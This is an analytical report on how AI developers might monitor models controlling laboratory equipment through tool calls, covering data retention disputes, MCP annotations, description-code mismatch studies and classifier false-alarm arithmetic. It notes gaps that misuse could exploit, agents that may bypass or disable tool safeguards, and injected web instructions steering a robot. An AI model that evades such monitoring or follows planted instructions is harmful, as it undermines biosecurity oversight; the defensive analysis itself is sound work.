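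What users say about their work is much less reassuring about misuse, because a person with a harmful aim has a reason to leave it out or describe something else. The developer cannot check the description against the contents of a tube. People can also spread a project over several conversations or accounts. To explain why Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests.

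Some tool calls come with hardly any conversation. A laboratory's scheduling software might prompt a model every morning to check the instruments and start the next saved run. The staff decided the purpose of the run in a meeting and had no reason to type it in.

#### Filters for dangerous biology work whatever the tool

A filter can detect a dangerous procedure or DNA sequence in an essay, a Python program or a synthesis order that the model is writing, regardless of which tool will receive the text. Filters also cover customers who have zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic for the models on that list, which are its most capable, even when Anthropic stores nothing.

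This objection holds when the biology appears in the text. If the model designs the experiment or fills in the sequence, a good filter can examine that text. The objection fails for a call that contains only well numbers or the number of a saved design.

The best reason to think that the gap is smaller than it first appears is that such calls may add little danger. A person who already has a complete procedure can run it on a liquid handler with ordinary laboratory software, as scientists have done for decades, without needing a model to start the run.

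But models can do more than start a run while still receiving little biological information. At Genentech, Claude adjusted the pipetting speed for different liquids. A model could also detect an uneven dilution from a series of plate-reader measurements and correct the next run without learning what was in the wells. Such practical help can make up for inexperience, which is one reason people fail in the laboratory. The most worrying cases are therefore those in which the model contributes skill and the text does not reveal the subject of the experiment.

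Filters also have trouble with evidence that builds up gradually. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the safeguards OpenAI used with zero retention judged each interaction separately before the company developed a new system in 2026. Twenty requests that each look routine might form a recognisable procedure when read together.

#### Confidentiality is a reason not to look

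Customers have legitimate reasons to keep data private. A drug company's experiments may be worth a great deal before it files a patent, and laws restrict who can see patients' records. Many organisations have promised their clients that no outsider will read the clients' data.

This conflict became public in June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including for customers who previously had zero retention. At the time, AWS's *Data retention* described a Bedrock setting, required for certain models, that let AWS share customers' data with the models' developers. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected in a post for Securosis that customers had chosen Bedrock because developers never saw their data. InfoQ (2026) called the concern legitimate for healthcare and finance but noted that Anthropic wanted the data to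 detect misuse, not for training. AWS now keeps and reviews the data itself and does not share it with developers.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems to look for patterns without letting their staff read the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, customers with zero retention keep the data on infrastructure they control, and automated systems examine related interactions together. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem and can decide whether to act, but its staff do not see the prompts.

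In September, Anthropic announced a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated checks that look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send warnings to the customer. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026 and is offering eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models in the meantime.

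These designs weaken the claim that confidentiality and monitoring are incompatible, but a warning's usefulness depends on who receives it. A bank or university can act on a warning about a stolen password or a rogue employee. If the people running the organisation are responsible for the misuse, warning them achieves little, so Anthropic would still need to do its own enforcement and choose carefully which customers may join.

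Both systems let software examine more text over a longer period, but even a month of a laboratory tool's `transfer` calls between numbered wells may still not identify the liquid or the robot. Confidentiality is a good reason to restrict who reads a customer's data, but a weaker reason not to tell a developer that a tool controls a liquid handler, since that need not reveal anything about the experiment.

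### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, addressed some of these problems in a July 2026 brief that draws on experts from its member companies. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* accepts that developers are not in a position to monitor the wider range of biological tools, but argues that they can monitor how their own models interact with those tools and the infrastructure around them.

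The brief is mainly about software, such as specialised AI models that help design proteins. An agent can help a user choose such a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its output, so the user needs less expertise. The brief also covers laboratory automation, and predicts that remote laboratories will lower the practical barriers further as outside software gains access to them.

The Forum recommends monitoring tool use separately from chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code, data access and long sequences of steps. For riskier work, it suggests restricting access, requiring extra authorisation, keeping logs and having people review what the model does. Developers could also give trusted users access for safe and defensive research before opening it more widely.

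The Forum does not expect safeguards inside individual biological tools to be enough. It cites a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as evidence that agents may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards. It wants protection at several points, including the model, the host and the tool, as well as screening by companies that make DNA.

The division between what developers can and cannot monitor is reasonable, but it is less clear in a real laboratory. The brief makes "developers and deployers" jointly responsible for monitoring interactions. A deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, may know exactly which robot is on the bench, while the model's developer may see only the tool call. The developer has to recognise that a tool is biological before it can monitor its model's interactions with biological tools.

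To do this automatically, developers would need examples of tool use to train and test classifiers. In a footnote to the brief, the Forum warns that suitable data may be difficult to find.

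## What a tool says about itself

A developer that wants to recognise laboratory tools can begin with their definitions. Whoever writes a tool usually also writes its name, description and annotations, and the developer normally has no code to check them against. The tool's author can be mistaken, vague, out of date or dishonest, and may leave out the fact that matters because nobody asked for it.

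### The four annotations

Annotations come closest to asking the author a direct question. MCP introduced them in its revision of March 2025, and a March 2026 post from Model Context Protocol explains the four that describe behaviour. Each is a yes-or-no "hint":

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not change anything in its environment.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may delete or overwrite things instead of only adding to them.
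- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same inputs is safe.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties or content, such as websites.

A host might skip the confirmation box for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one and retry an idempotent one after a failure. It might also check what an open-world tool returns, in case an attacker has planted instructions there for the model.

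All hints are optional, and the host should assume the more dangerous answer for any that is missing. It should treat a tool with no hints as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The host should therefore treat an unlabelled weather lookup the same way as an unlabelled robot.

Authors can also lie, for example by labelling a tool read-only when it deletes files, which is why hosts must not rely on annotations from untrusted servers. The specification lets each host decide which servers to trust, and according to the March post, most hosts trust whatever the user has installed.

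The rule can protect a user from a stranger's server, but it gives much less protection to an AI developer worried about misuse, because the same customer may have written the server, installed it and chosen the host.

Many tools have no annotations at all. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) covers 98,291 tools on remote servers in MCP's official registry. One publisher supplied 45 percent of these tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Among the other tools, 47 percent had no annotations, although 74 percent of the full set had at least one. The study leaves out local servers, which run on the user's own computer, as the PyLabRobot server does. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that 58.8 percent of tools in a random sample of local servers lacked safety annotations.

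### Labels for a pipetting robot and a DNA order

An author cannot use the hints to say that a tool has a physical effect, even by filling in every one honestly. The table pairs three laboratory tools with ordinary office software and gives reasonable labels for each.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 100 rows from one spreadsheet to another | No | Yes | No | No |
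| Move 100 microlitres from one well to another | No | Yes | No | No |
| Post a comment on a public website | No | No | No | Yes |
| Order the gene for green fluorescent protein | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read a file | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Read an incubator's temperature | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | No |

The labels within each pair are identical. Four yes-or-no questions allow only 16 combinations of answers, and none of the questions is about physical equipment or biology.

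Some of these labels are debatable. One developer might call a liquid transfer destructive because nobody can unmix two liquids, while another might say that it only adds something to a well. The March post acknowledges that "external" can mean anything beyond one computer or anything beyond a company's network, so a robot in the next room may or may not count as external. Given the available labels, it is sensible for the PyLabRobot server to label tools that move equipment "destructive", but a host receives the same label from a tool that empties a recycling bin.

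The hints also don't cover what happens when a call goes wrong. Suppose the network fails just after a robot receives an instruction to move 100 microlitres. The host does not know whether the liquid moved. It can tell from the missing idempotent label that a second attempt could double the volume, but no hint gives it a way to check what happened to the first. Cancelling a DNA order can be just as uncertain, since the supplier may already have started work. Trofimov and Novikov describe eight types of failure like these, using examples such as software paying an invoice twice, and conclude that the hints cannot fully express the information a program would need to prevent any of them.

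### Whether hosts should use labels they cannot trust

MCP's designers disagreed from the start about whether annotations were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could rely on it, but during the review of the original proposal he asked "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable" (the client is the host's side of the connection). Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each host decide how much weight to give them.

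In the March post, the maintainers defend this compromise by pointing to policy engines, programs that apply an organisation's rules to each action. A rule might require approval for every destructive tool, or block open-world tools once the model has read private data. The maintainers argue that a hint does not need to be perfectly reliable if the engine also checks other signals. A laboratory could set a rule that a tool marked read-only runs without approval only if the laboratory's own staff wrote the server and the network connection cannot carry commands to a robot.

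This is a good answer for a laboratory that controls its own network. A developer has fewer signals to check, mainly the inputs, the results and the conversation. It could still learn from a contradiction, such as a read-only label on a tool that accepts a volume to dispense. But the developer sees the label only if the host passes it on, and OpenAI's tool format has no field for it.

Spahr-Summers's question also has a partial answer that needs no other signals, because a false warning does less harm than a false reassurance. A host that acts on a false warning makes the user click an unnecessary confirmation box, while a host that acts on a false reassurance skips a check the user needed. Hosmer's advice is therefore right for reassurances but too strict for warnings. However, MCP's cautious defaults make warnings less valuable, since a host that follows them already treats an unlabelled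 tool as destructive.

Most hosts do not use the labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the default settings of 41 open-source hosts and kits for building hosts. In 39, labelling an ordinary tool as destructive made no difference to whether the host asked for approval. Only one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, based that decision on annotations. Hosmer wanted hosts to ignore labels from untrusted servers, but most of these hosts also ignore labels from trusted ones.

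### Proposals for richer annotations

The March post listed five open proposals for new annotations or similar features. The most developed, from staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would label tools by trust and data sensitivity. Another would add a broad set of annotations for governance and for how hosts present tools to users. The other three would each add a single label (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` or `trustedHint`).

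The MCP project has since formed a Tool Annotations Interest Group, facilitated by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. In the group's charter, dated 20 April 2026, all four proposals on its agenda were still drafts. Two were the broader proposals from March, one was for checks before a tool runs, and one was for stating which models suit a tool. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification, and its page on the MCP site still gives the original four hints as the current set. No proposal on either list mentions physical equipment in its title.

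The group is also considering whether annotations should change from one call to the next. This could matter in a laboratory. For example, a fixed label on IvoryOS's catch-all `execute-task` tool would have to cover both reading a thermometer and moving a robotic arm, while a label for each call could distinguish them.

#### Would a "controls physical equipment" label pass?

The March post offers a tentative list of questions for judging new annotations. Those questions would apply if someone proposed a fifth hint for tools that control physical equipment.

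The maintainers' first question is what a host would do differently, an objection that Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, raised to an early draft of the governance proposal. Another confirmation box would not be a good enough answer, since the destructive hint already justifies one. But a host could refuse to let users approve a physical tool permanently, ask whether someone is beside the machine, and never repeat a call automatically after losing the reply. It would help developers most if the host passed the label to the model with the rest of the tool's definition, because the developer could then apply its laboratory safeguards to that conversation. Developers would also have to add a field for the label to their own tool formats.

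The maintainers also ask whether a label is useful when the host doesn't trust its author. This one would be useful up to a point. A host could act on a "yes" from anyone, because few people have a reason to pretend that a weather lookup moves a robot, but a "no" from an unknown author would prove little.

The default would be harder to choose. If a missing label meant "yes", to match the cautious defaults of the existing hints, a host might ask the user whether the bench is clear before looking up a forecast. If it meant "no", hosts would treat every existing laboratory server as non-physical until its author updated it.

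A laboratory that runs both the host and the server might not need a standard label. MCP definitions have a `_meta` field for private information, and the maintainers suggest testing ideas there before proposing them. The laboratory could write its own software to read the field. But other companies' hosts would ignore it, so a private label would not help a developer recognise laboratories in general.

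The proposed label would help a host understand combinations of tools. For example, a model that can read web pages and move a robot could follow an instruction that an attacker had planted on a page. With the label, a host could recognise this combination and require approval for every movement after the model had read outside content.

The remaining test is whether the label is a hint, which is useful even if some authors get it wrong, or a contract, which is useful only if it is true. The maintainers say that contracts belong in the systems that control access or run the tool, not in annotations. A physical-equipment label would work as a hint for preventing accidents, because honest laboratories would benefit from it even if others filled it in badly. To prevent misuse, it would have to be a contract, since a person with a harmful aim could leave it out. The proposal could therefore pass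 the maintainers' test as a way to prevent accidents, but not as a way to prevent misuse.

### How often descriptions match the code

Because annotations contain so little information, a developer must rely mainly on tools' names and descriptions. Two large studies published in 2026 compared these with servers' code.

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,240 servers from three online marketplaces. Their software traced how the functions in each server called one another. Language models summarised what the code did and what the documentation described, and the software measured how similar the two summaries were. The summaries matched fully for 5,303 servers, while the match was below 80 percent for 1,393 (13.6 percent of the total).

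This figure is only a rough guide to what models receive, because the researchers compared the code with servers' README and manifest files rather than with the tool definitions. They found, for instance, that the documentation for a stock-trading server did not mention its functions for submitting and cancelling orders. Someone deciding whether to install the server could miss these functions, but a model would see a tool named `submit_order` if the server offered one. The researchers also chose to ignore features that an author described but had not built, and they do not report that anyone checked the software's results.

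*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 19,200 tools, on 2,214 servers written in Python, with the name, description and list of inputs that the model receives. For each tool, the researchers' software collected the main function, the other functions it relied on and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the internet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the description and the code agreed.

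The judge found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2 percent of the tools with a usable description and 9.9 percent of all tools. Mismatched tools appeared on 35 percent of the servers, but the 8 percent of all servers that had three or more accounted for 60 percent of the mismatches, perhaps because their developers had carried the same habits and templates from one tool to the next.

Claude's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on how the question was worded. Two of the researchers checked 400 results by hand, and a third settled disagreements. On these tools, Claude found only 47 percent of the mismatches when the prompt asked whether the description and code were consistent. When the prompt asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them but raised many more false alarms. The researchers therefore used both prompts and had Claude settle any disagreement between the answers,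 a method that found 97 percent of the mismatches. A developer using a model to check descriptions would need to test its prompts just as carefully.

The hand check also suggests that the headline rate is slightly low. Five of the 200 checked tools that the judge had passed were mismatched, and eight of the 200 that it had flagged were not. If the same error rates applied to every tool with a usable description, the true rate would be about 13 percent. That rate is similar to the figure from Li and colleagues only by coincidence, since they counted servers and Shi and colleagues counted tools.

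On this evidence, most public descriptions are broadly accurate, so they are worth reading. The evidence is weaker for laboratories, because both samples came from public marketplaces and none of Li and colleagues' 36 categories is for laboratory equipment. Neither study could include a server that a laboratory wrote for itself and never published.

A description can also match the code and still be of little use. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, assessed the quality of 856 descriptions from 103 servers but did not check whether they were true. A language model scored each description against a six-component rubric and found at least one weakness in 97 percent of them, such as unstated limitations, missing guidance on when to use the tool or unexplained inputs. Because almost every description failed, the rubric is probably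 too strict to identify the serious cases. It is more informative that 56 percent did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

### Omission, vagueness, error and deceit

These studies use different categories, but a developer most needs to know why a description is misleading, because each cause requires a different remedy.

#### Omission

Some descriptions leave out something the tool does. In the sample from Shi and colleagues, one tool was described as returning the text of a document, but it also saved a copy of the processed document to disk. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the mismatches. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The researchers suggest that some programmers do not realise that MCP's Python kit can take the description from a note inside the code, so they write no note and the model receives no description.

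Asking a tool's author for the missing information can fix an honest omission. A software kit could require a description before publishing a tool, or ask the author whether the tool controls equipment. Most people who write laboratory servers would have no reason to answer falsely. But they can only describe what they know when they write the tool, and they don't know what a customer will put in the wells a year later.

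#### Vagueness

Shi and colleagues found a tool described as "Process some data" that only put two inputs into a fixed sentence. The description "runs the next step" would be just as uninformative for a laboratory tool. Tool developers can usually fix this by rewriting the description, and a language model can help.

Fuller descriptions also have drawbacks. When Hasan and colleagues expanded descriptions to cover every part of their rubric, the models' success rate on test tasks rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the models took 67 percent more steps and did worse in about one case in six. A tool author who pays for the model's time may reasonably prefer a short description.

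Rewriting the description also doesn't help with a general-purpose tool such as a code runner, because its description may already be clear, true and complete. A developer has to look at the individual call instead.

#### Error

Descriptions become wrong when programmers change the code without updating the text, or when they describe a feature they intend to build. Shi and colleagues found that the most common type of mismatch, at 35 percent of the total, was a description that claimed more than the code did. Such a tool usually does less than its description suggests, which is mildly reassuring about hidden dangers. But if a tool's author says it controls a liquid handler when it only produces a simulated result, a developer might waste effort on it or even block a harmless user.

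A tool can also lack a safeguard that its description includes. One trading tool's author wrote that users would have to approve each order before the tool submitted it, but the code submitted orders immediately. A DNA ordering tool with the same fault could place an order that a scientist had meant only to review. A developer that read the description would believe that a person checked every purchase.

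Comparing the description with the code, as these researchers did, can catch errors like this. This works for public code, but when a laboratory writes its own server, or a supplier runs one on its own computers, the developer usually has no code to compare. Even a correct result can go out of date, because an author can change a description after a user has approved the tool.

#### Deceit

Clearer guidance or a better form will not stop someone from deliberately misdescribing a tool. The developer needs evidence that does not depend on that person's word, such as the tool's code, its behaviour or confirmation from another party.

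Neither large comparison measured how often authors deceive. Shi and colleagues counted mismatches regardless of intent, and a false sentence can come from a liar or from a programmer who forgot to update it. Li and colleagues suggest that the author may have wanted to conceal an undocumented function, but neglect would leave the same gap, so their 13 percent is not an estimate of dishonesty.

These studies also look mainly for servers that could mislead the people who install them or the models that use them. In the case that matters most for biological misuse, the customer built the tool and knows exactly what it does, and the developer is the one who is misled. Such a tool could have an accurate history as a public project and a new description on one person's computer. Its description could also be vague, which would look normal because 56 percent of descriptions already fail to explain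 the tool's purpose.

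## Recognising laboratory tools from descriptions and calls

Even an honest description helps a developer only if someone reads it, and there are far too many tools for people to check. A developer could instead use a classifier, like those it already runs to detect misuse, to decide whether each tool operates laboratory equipment. The classifier could read the tool's definition, which rarely changes, or the model's calls to the tool, which continue as long as the customer uses it.

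A classifier can miss a laboratory tool or wrongly flag another tool as one. A tool named `transfer` might move liquid, money or files, so its name alone is not enough to classify it. If the classifier also receives the tool's inputs, and these are a source well, a destination well and a volume, it will probably classify the tool correctly. A developer can reduce misses by setting the classifier to flag anything that faintly resembles laboratory equipment, but this increases false alarms.

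### The AI Security Institute's study of 177,436 tools

In *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to sort 177,436 public tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

The researchers searched GitHub, the main code-sharing website, for projects that mentioned "mcp server". They added servers from a registry called Smithery and checked their coverage against two popular lists. From 73,338 candidates, they removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred (bookmarked) and entries that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified as not being real servers. They also required each server's documentation to define its tools clearly, which left 19,388 servers. A laboratory server whose documentation didn't meet this requirement would have been removed before any classifier labelled what it did.

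#### How Claude sorted the tools

Claude sorted each tool into one of three groups based on the tool's name, description and inputs, along with a summary of the server. Perception tools gather information, for example by searching a database. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, process information. Action tools change something outside the model, such as a file, a bank balance or the position of a drone.

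The groups come from a US government classification scheme that NIST published in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) after a workshop with about 140 experts. One of the scheme's seven types of action tools, "physical extensions", includes robotic arms, robots in open environments and laboratory tools. The AISI researchers therefore had Claude classify every tool in the collection by whether it acted on the physical world. But the category includes both pipetting robots and drones, so counting the tools in it would not show how many were laboratory tools.

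To find out what work the tools were for, the researchers used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. It lists 18,796 tasks, too many to fit into one prompt, so Claude first picked one of 12 broad domains, then one of roughly 33 groups within it, then one of roughly 47 tasks within that group. Existing conversion tables linked the tasks to occupations.

The researchers also measured how much was at stake in each occupation, using an O\*NET survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's image, reputation or finances. This is a reasonable measure for accountants, but a regulator interested in biology would need a different one, because a laboratory technician who makes few important decisions may still handle hazardous material.

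#### How people checked the sorting

Fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on whether an item was for perception, reasoning or action in 81 percent of cases. In 85 percent of those cases they also agreed on the narrower type, so they agreed on both in about 69 percent of all cases.

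For the 12 domains of work, agreement was 78 percent for servers and 74 percent for individual tools. Claude's choices among the narrower tasks were less reliable, so the researchers mainly used the broad domains. The people often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement when assigning servers to domains was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some of Claude's apparent mistakes may therefore be due to unclear categories.

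These figures provide very little information about laboratory tools, because a random sample is unlikely to contain any. Even if one public tool in a thousand operated laboratory equipment, a sample of 100 would include none about 90 percent of the time. A developer would have to test its classifier on known laboratory tools mixed with the software most easily confused with them, such as robot simulators and databases of laboratory samples.

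#### What the study found

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Scientific research and technical analysis accounted for 5 percent of the tools (8,989) and 3 percent of downloads. This domain is much broader than laboratory work. It includes a cluster of chemistry and biology tools, but also weather and mathematics tools, and the researchers' two example servers are for taking apart compiled software and for web research.

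Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months. A chart caption in AISI's post gives the starting share as 24 percent, but the full paper gives 27 percent in its abstract, results and conclusion, so 27 is the better figure. Several other numbers also differ slightly between the two, perhaps because the post used an earlier version of the data.

Download figures are a seriously limited measure of use. They count installations, not calls, so a server that a laboratory installed once and ran every day for a year would add very little to the total. The researchers could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records. On one of the two download sites, the 13 most popular servers accounted for 79 percent of downloads, so a mistake about one of them could noticeably change the result.

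The researchers examined payments more closely, because the project was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. They counted 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Claude rated each server on a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment functions
- 1: can only view information, such as past payments
- 2: can create a payment request or link
- 3: can pay through another company, such as PayPal
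- 4: can pay directly, as with a cryptocurrency wallet

Six people who checked these ratings agreed with Claude 83 percent of the time. The researchers noticed a trend towards tools that make direct cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse and receive less oversight.

A similar scale would suit laboratories better than a yes-or-no label. Benchling's server, which searches records, would rate a 1. Opentrons' own server, which writes protocols without running them, would rate a 2. A tool that submitted experiments to a remote laboratory would rate a 3, and the volunteer-written servers that move liquid directly would rate a 4. A developer could then concentrate on levels 3 and 4. A lower rating would not always mean less risk, though, because writing the instructions may take more skill than starting the robot.

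#### Monitoring by regulators

The researchers propose that governments monitor public tools as an early warning system, so that oversight extends beyond what models write. Their example is a server for a cryptocurrency wallet from the exchange Coinbase. The server appeared on GitHub in January 2025, months before Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website. Such wallets had still not shown up in surveys of financial firms when the researchers wrote. A regulator that spotted a trend this way could interview companies or ask AI developers for data on actual use.

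Health or biosecurity officials could do the same for laboratory equipment. If several servers for one brand of liquid handler appeared within a month, they could ask the manufacturer who was using them and for what. This would be cheap and would not require access to anyone's conversations. It would work better for studying trends than for detecting misuse, because a public listing identifies the server's author but not the people who run it.

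The method also misses private tools, and the researchers expect it to stop being useful if AI agents start to build their own tools as they need them. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. These servers were public, but a scientist who can have a model write a connection to an instrument in an afternoon has less reason to look for a published one or to publish their own.

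### The growth of general-purpose tools

General-purpose tools, such as web browsers and command lines, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads during the study period, according to AISI. Their share of published servers stayed at about a fifth, so the growth came from people downloading them more, not from programmers publishing a larger proportion of them. Servers that could take actions accounted for 94 percent of the downloads.

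A code runner's definition does not specify whether its code will draw a graph or move a robotic arm, so even a perfect classifier would put both uses in the same category. The AISI researchers make a similar point by contrasting a cryptocurrency transfer tool, which has a clear risk, with a browser, which can download a necessary file or a malicious one. They accept that their method cannot meaningfully track what people do with general-purpose tools.

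They suggest monitoring published skills. This would have found the Scripps skill for writing Opentrons protocols, but it would miss instructions that a laboratory wrote for itself.

The figures show that a developer which inspected only definitions would learn little about a large and growing share of what its customers install. They do not show that laboratories are switching to general-purpose tools, because browser automation and other kinds of computer control drove much of the growth, and most of the downloads were probably for software work.

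### Two larger collections

Two later studies gathered many more tools and could have counted those for laboratories. *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026), by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, covers 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories. Cohere collected the tools' names and descriptions in May 2026 to find out which jobs AI agents might take over. A language model compared each tool with the closest task in O\*NET and judged whether the tool could carry out the whole task or only help a person do it.

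Only about one tool in forty passed, and 419 of 923 occupations had no matching tools. The study gives no count of laboratory tools, and its test would probably exclude most of them. Cohere deliberately filtered out tools that handle single steps of a process that a person coordinates, and moving 100 microlitres between wells is one step in a technician's task. Of the 1,136 categories of work among the tools that failed, 693 were single steps like this. An occupation with no matching tools may therefore still have tools for many of its steps. Cohere is releasing the collection, so other researchers could search it for laboratory equipment.

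In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools, written in seven programming languages, from the source code of servers they found through 17 marketplaces. They discarded about a fifth of the tools because the description was missing or unreadable, or the code did not show what inputs the tool took. Any developer that relied on descriptions would face the same problem.

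A language model designed categories for the remaining tools, tested them on samples and revised them when too many tools did not fit. The resulting map has 18 broad domains and 58,915 narrow groups, each meant to contain tools that do the same job. A second language model judged that 87 percent of a random sample of 200 tools were in the right group, and two of the researchers checked its judgements on half the sample.

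None of the 18 domains is for laboratories or physical equipment, but the groups are narrow enough to separate laboratory techniques. One group is for chromatin accessibility profiling, a way of finding which stretches of DNA are open for a cell to use, and its tools appear to analyse data. A group for liquid handling could exist too, but the researchers give no count of laboratory tools. They also warn that the map may lack rare capabilities, because they built its first version from only 5,000 servers.

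| Study | Tools | Source of the tools | Likely place for a pipetting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 177,436 | Servers' documentation | "Physical extensions", with drones and other robots |
| Cohere | 696,291 | Directory listings | Left out as one step of a larger task |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,328,233 | Source code | A narrow group in a general domain such as research |

Tang and colleagues report that 85 percent of tools serve purposes other than software development, while AISI puts 67 percent in software and IT. Most of the difference probably comes from the categories. Tang's map has separate domains for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence, much of which AISI would have counted as IT. If two careful studies can differ this much about the largest category, a count of laboratory tools would also depend heavily on the definition, such as whether it includes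 a simulator, a sample database or a tool that searches a robot's manual.

The closest available count comes from the science platform mentioned earlier, which has roughly 120 tools for laboratory operations. The volunteer servers for Opentrons and PyLabRobot and the IvoryOS server together offer 42 tools. Laboratory tools therefore number at least in the low hundreds and are a tiny fraction of the total.

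### Why most flags could be false alarms

When a classifier looks for something rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 200 of 700,000 public tools run laboratory equipment, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those 200.

| | 1 percent false alarms | 0.1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tools flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Laboratory tools missed | 10 | 10 |
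| Other tools flagged | 6,998 | 700 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.6% | 21% |

In the first case, the classifier classifies 99 percent of all tools correctly, but 37 of every 38 flags are wrong. If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 600 hours in the first case and about 74 in the second.

The share of flags that are correct is rs / (rs + (1 − r)f), where r is the share of tools that run laboratory equipment, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. When r is very small, f matters much more than s. A classifier that caught all 200 laboratory tools but had a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be right in only 2.8 percent of its flags. If there were 1,000 laboratory tools instead of 200, the first classifier would be right in about 12 percent of its flags.

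The example may underestimate how well a classifier would recognise clearly described tools. Words such as "pipette", "microlitre" and "thermocycler" are rare outside laboratories, so a classifier could recognise an honest and detailed description with very few false alarms. Most of the remaining errors would probably involve related software, such as simulators and sample databases. However, if many laboratory tools have vague descriptions like "runs the next step", a classifier is unlikely to catch the 95 percent assumed in the example.

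A correct flag also shows only that a tool belongs to a laboratory. Nearly all of the 190 tools would belong to people doing legitimate work, so a flag would be a very poor reason to suspect a customer of misuse. The developer could use it to decide where to apply its biological safeguards more carefully.

A developer could classify the tool definitions that customers' software sends to its models, without searching public directories, and would also have the calls its models make. The definitions would include private tools that none of the three studies could cover.

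### What live calls add

A tool's inputs can reveal that it is laboratory equipment even when its description doesn't. Suppose a tool is described only as "moves items between positions". If the model only ever calls it with positions from A1 to H12, the pattern fits the most common laboratory plate, which has 96 wells in eight rows and twelve columns. The same labels could refer to cells in a spreadsheet, but most spreadsheets extend beyond row 12 or column H. If each call also contains a number between 1 and 1,000, it could be a volume in microlitres.

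The order of the calls may be more distinctive than any single input, and few office programs would produce either of the following sequences. A liquid handler picks up a tip, draws up liquid, dispenses it, discards the tip and repeats with a new one. Copying DNA involves heating a sample to about 95°C, cooling it to around 60°C and warming it to 72°C, usually 25 to 35 times.

Results and errors also provide clues. A plate reader returns a grid of measurements, often 96 of them. A robot might report that a tip is missing, that a plate is not in place or that a tube contains too little liquid. These messages usually come from the manufacturer's software, so they may be specific even when the MCP server's author described the tool vaguely. The delay between a call and its result could also help, since a robotic arm needs seconds to do what a simulator can do almost instantly.

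These clues can be combined with the description. In the hypothetical example, suppose the first classifier has flagged 190 laboratory tools and 6,998 others. A second check looks for calls that fit a 96-well plate and finds them for 80 percent of the laboratory tools and 2 percent of the others. That would leave 152 laboratory tools and 140 others, so about 52 percent of the remaining flags would be correct, up from 2.6 percent.

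The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice they would share some. A simulator has the same description and receives the same calls as the robot it imitates, so it would probably pass both checks. The second check also wrongly rejects 38 laboratory tools that the first had flagged, for example because they use tubes instead of plates. It could find the ten laboratory tools that the first check missed only if the developer examined the calls to every tool, including the hundreds of thousands that the first check did not flag.

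Only the calls can show that a general-purpose tool is being used to control laboratory equipment. They can contain many clues when the model writes the program, but few when it runs one that the laboratory has saved.

#### Evidence from existing monitors

Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls is the best public evidence that a model can interpret calls in this way. In the study, Claude identified the handling of metallic sodium in laboratories. But Claude also had the conversation and the customer's instructions, so the study does not show how much it could have inferred from the calls alone. The study also does not show how many laboratories Claude missed, because the researchers had no independent list of customers with laboratory equipment.

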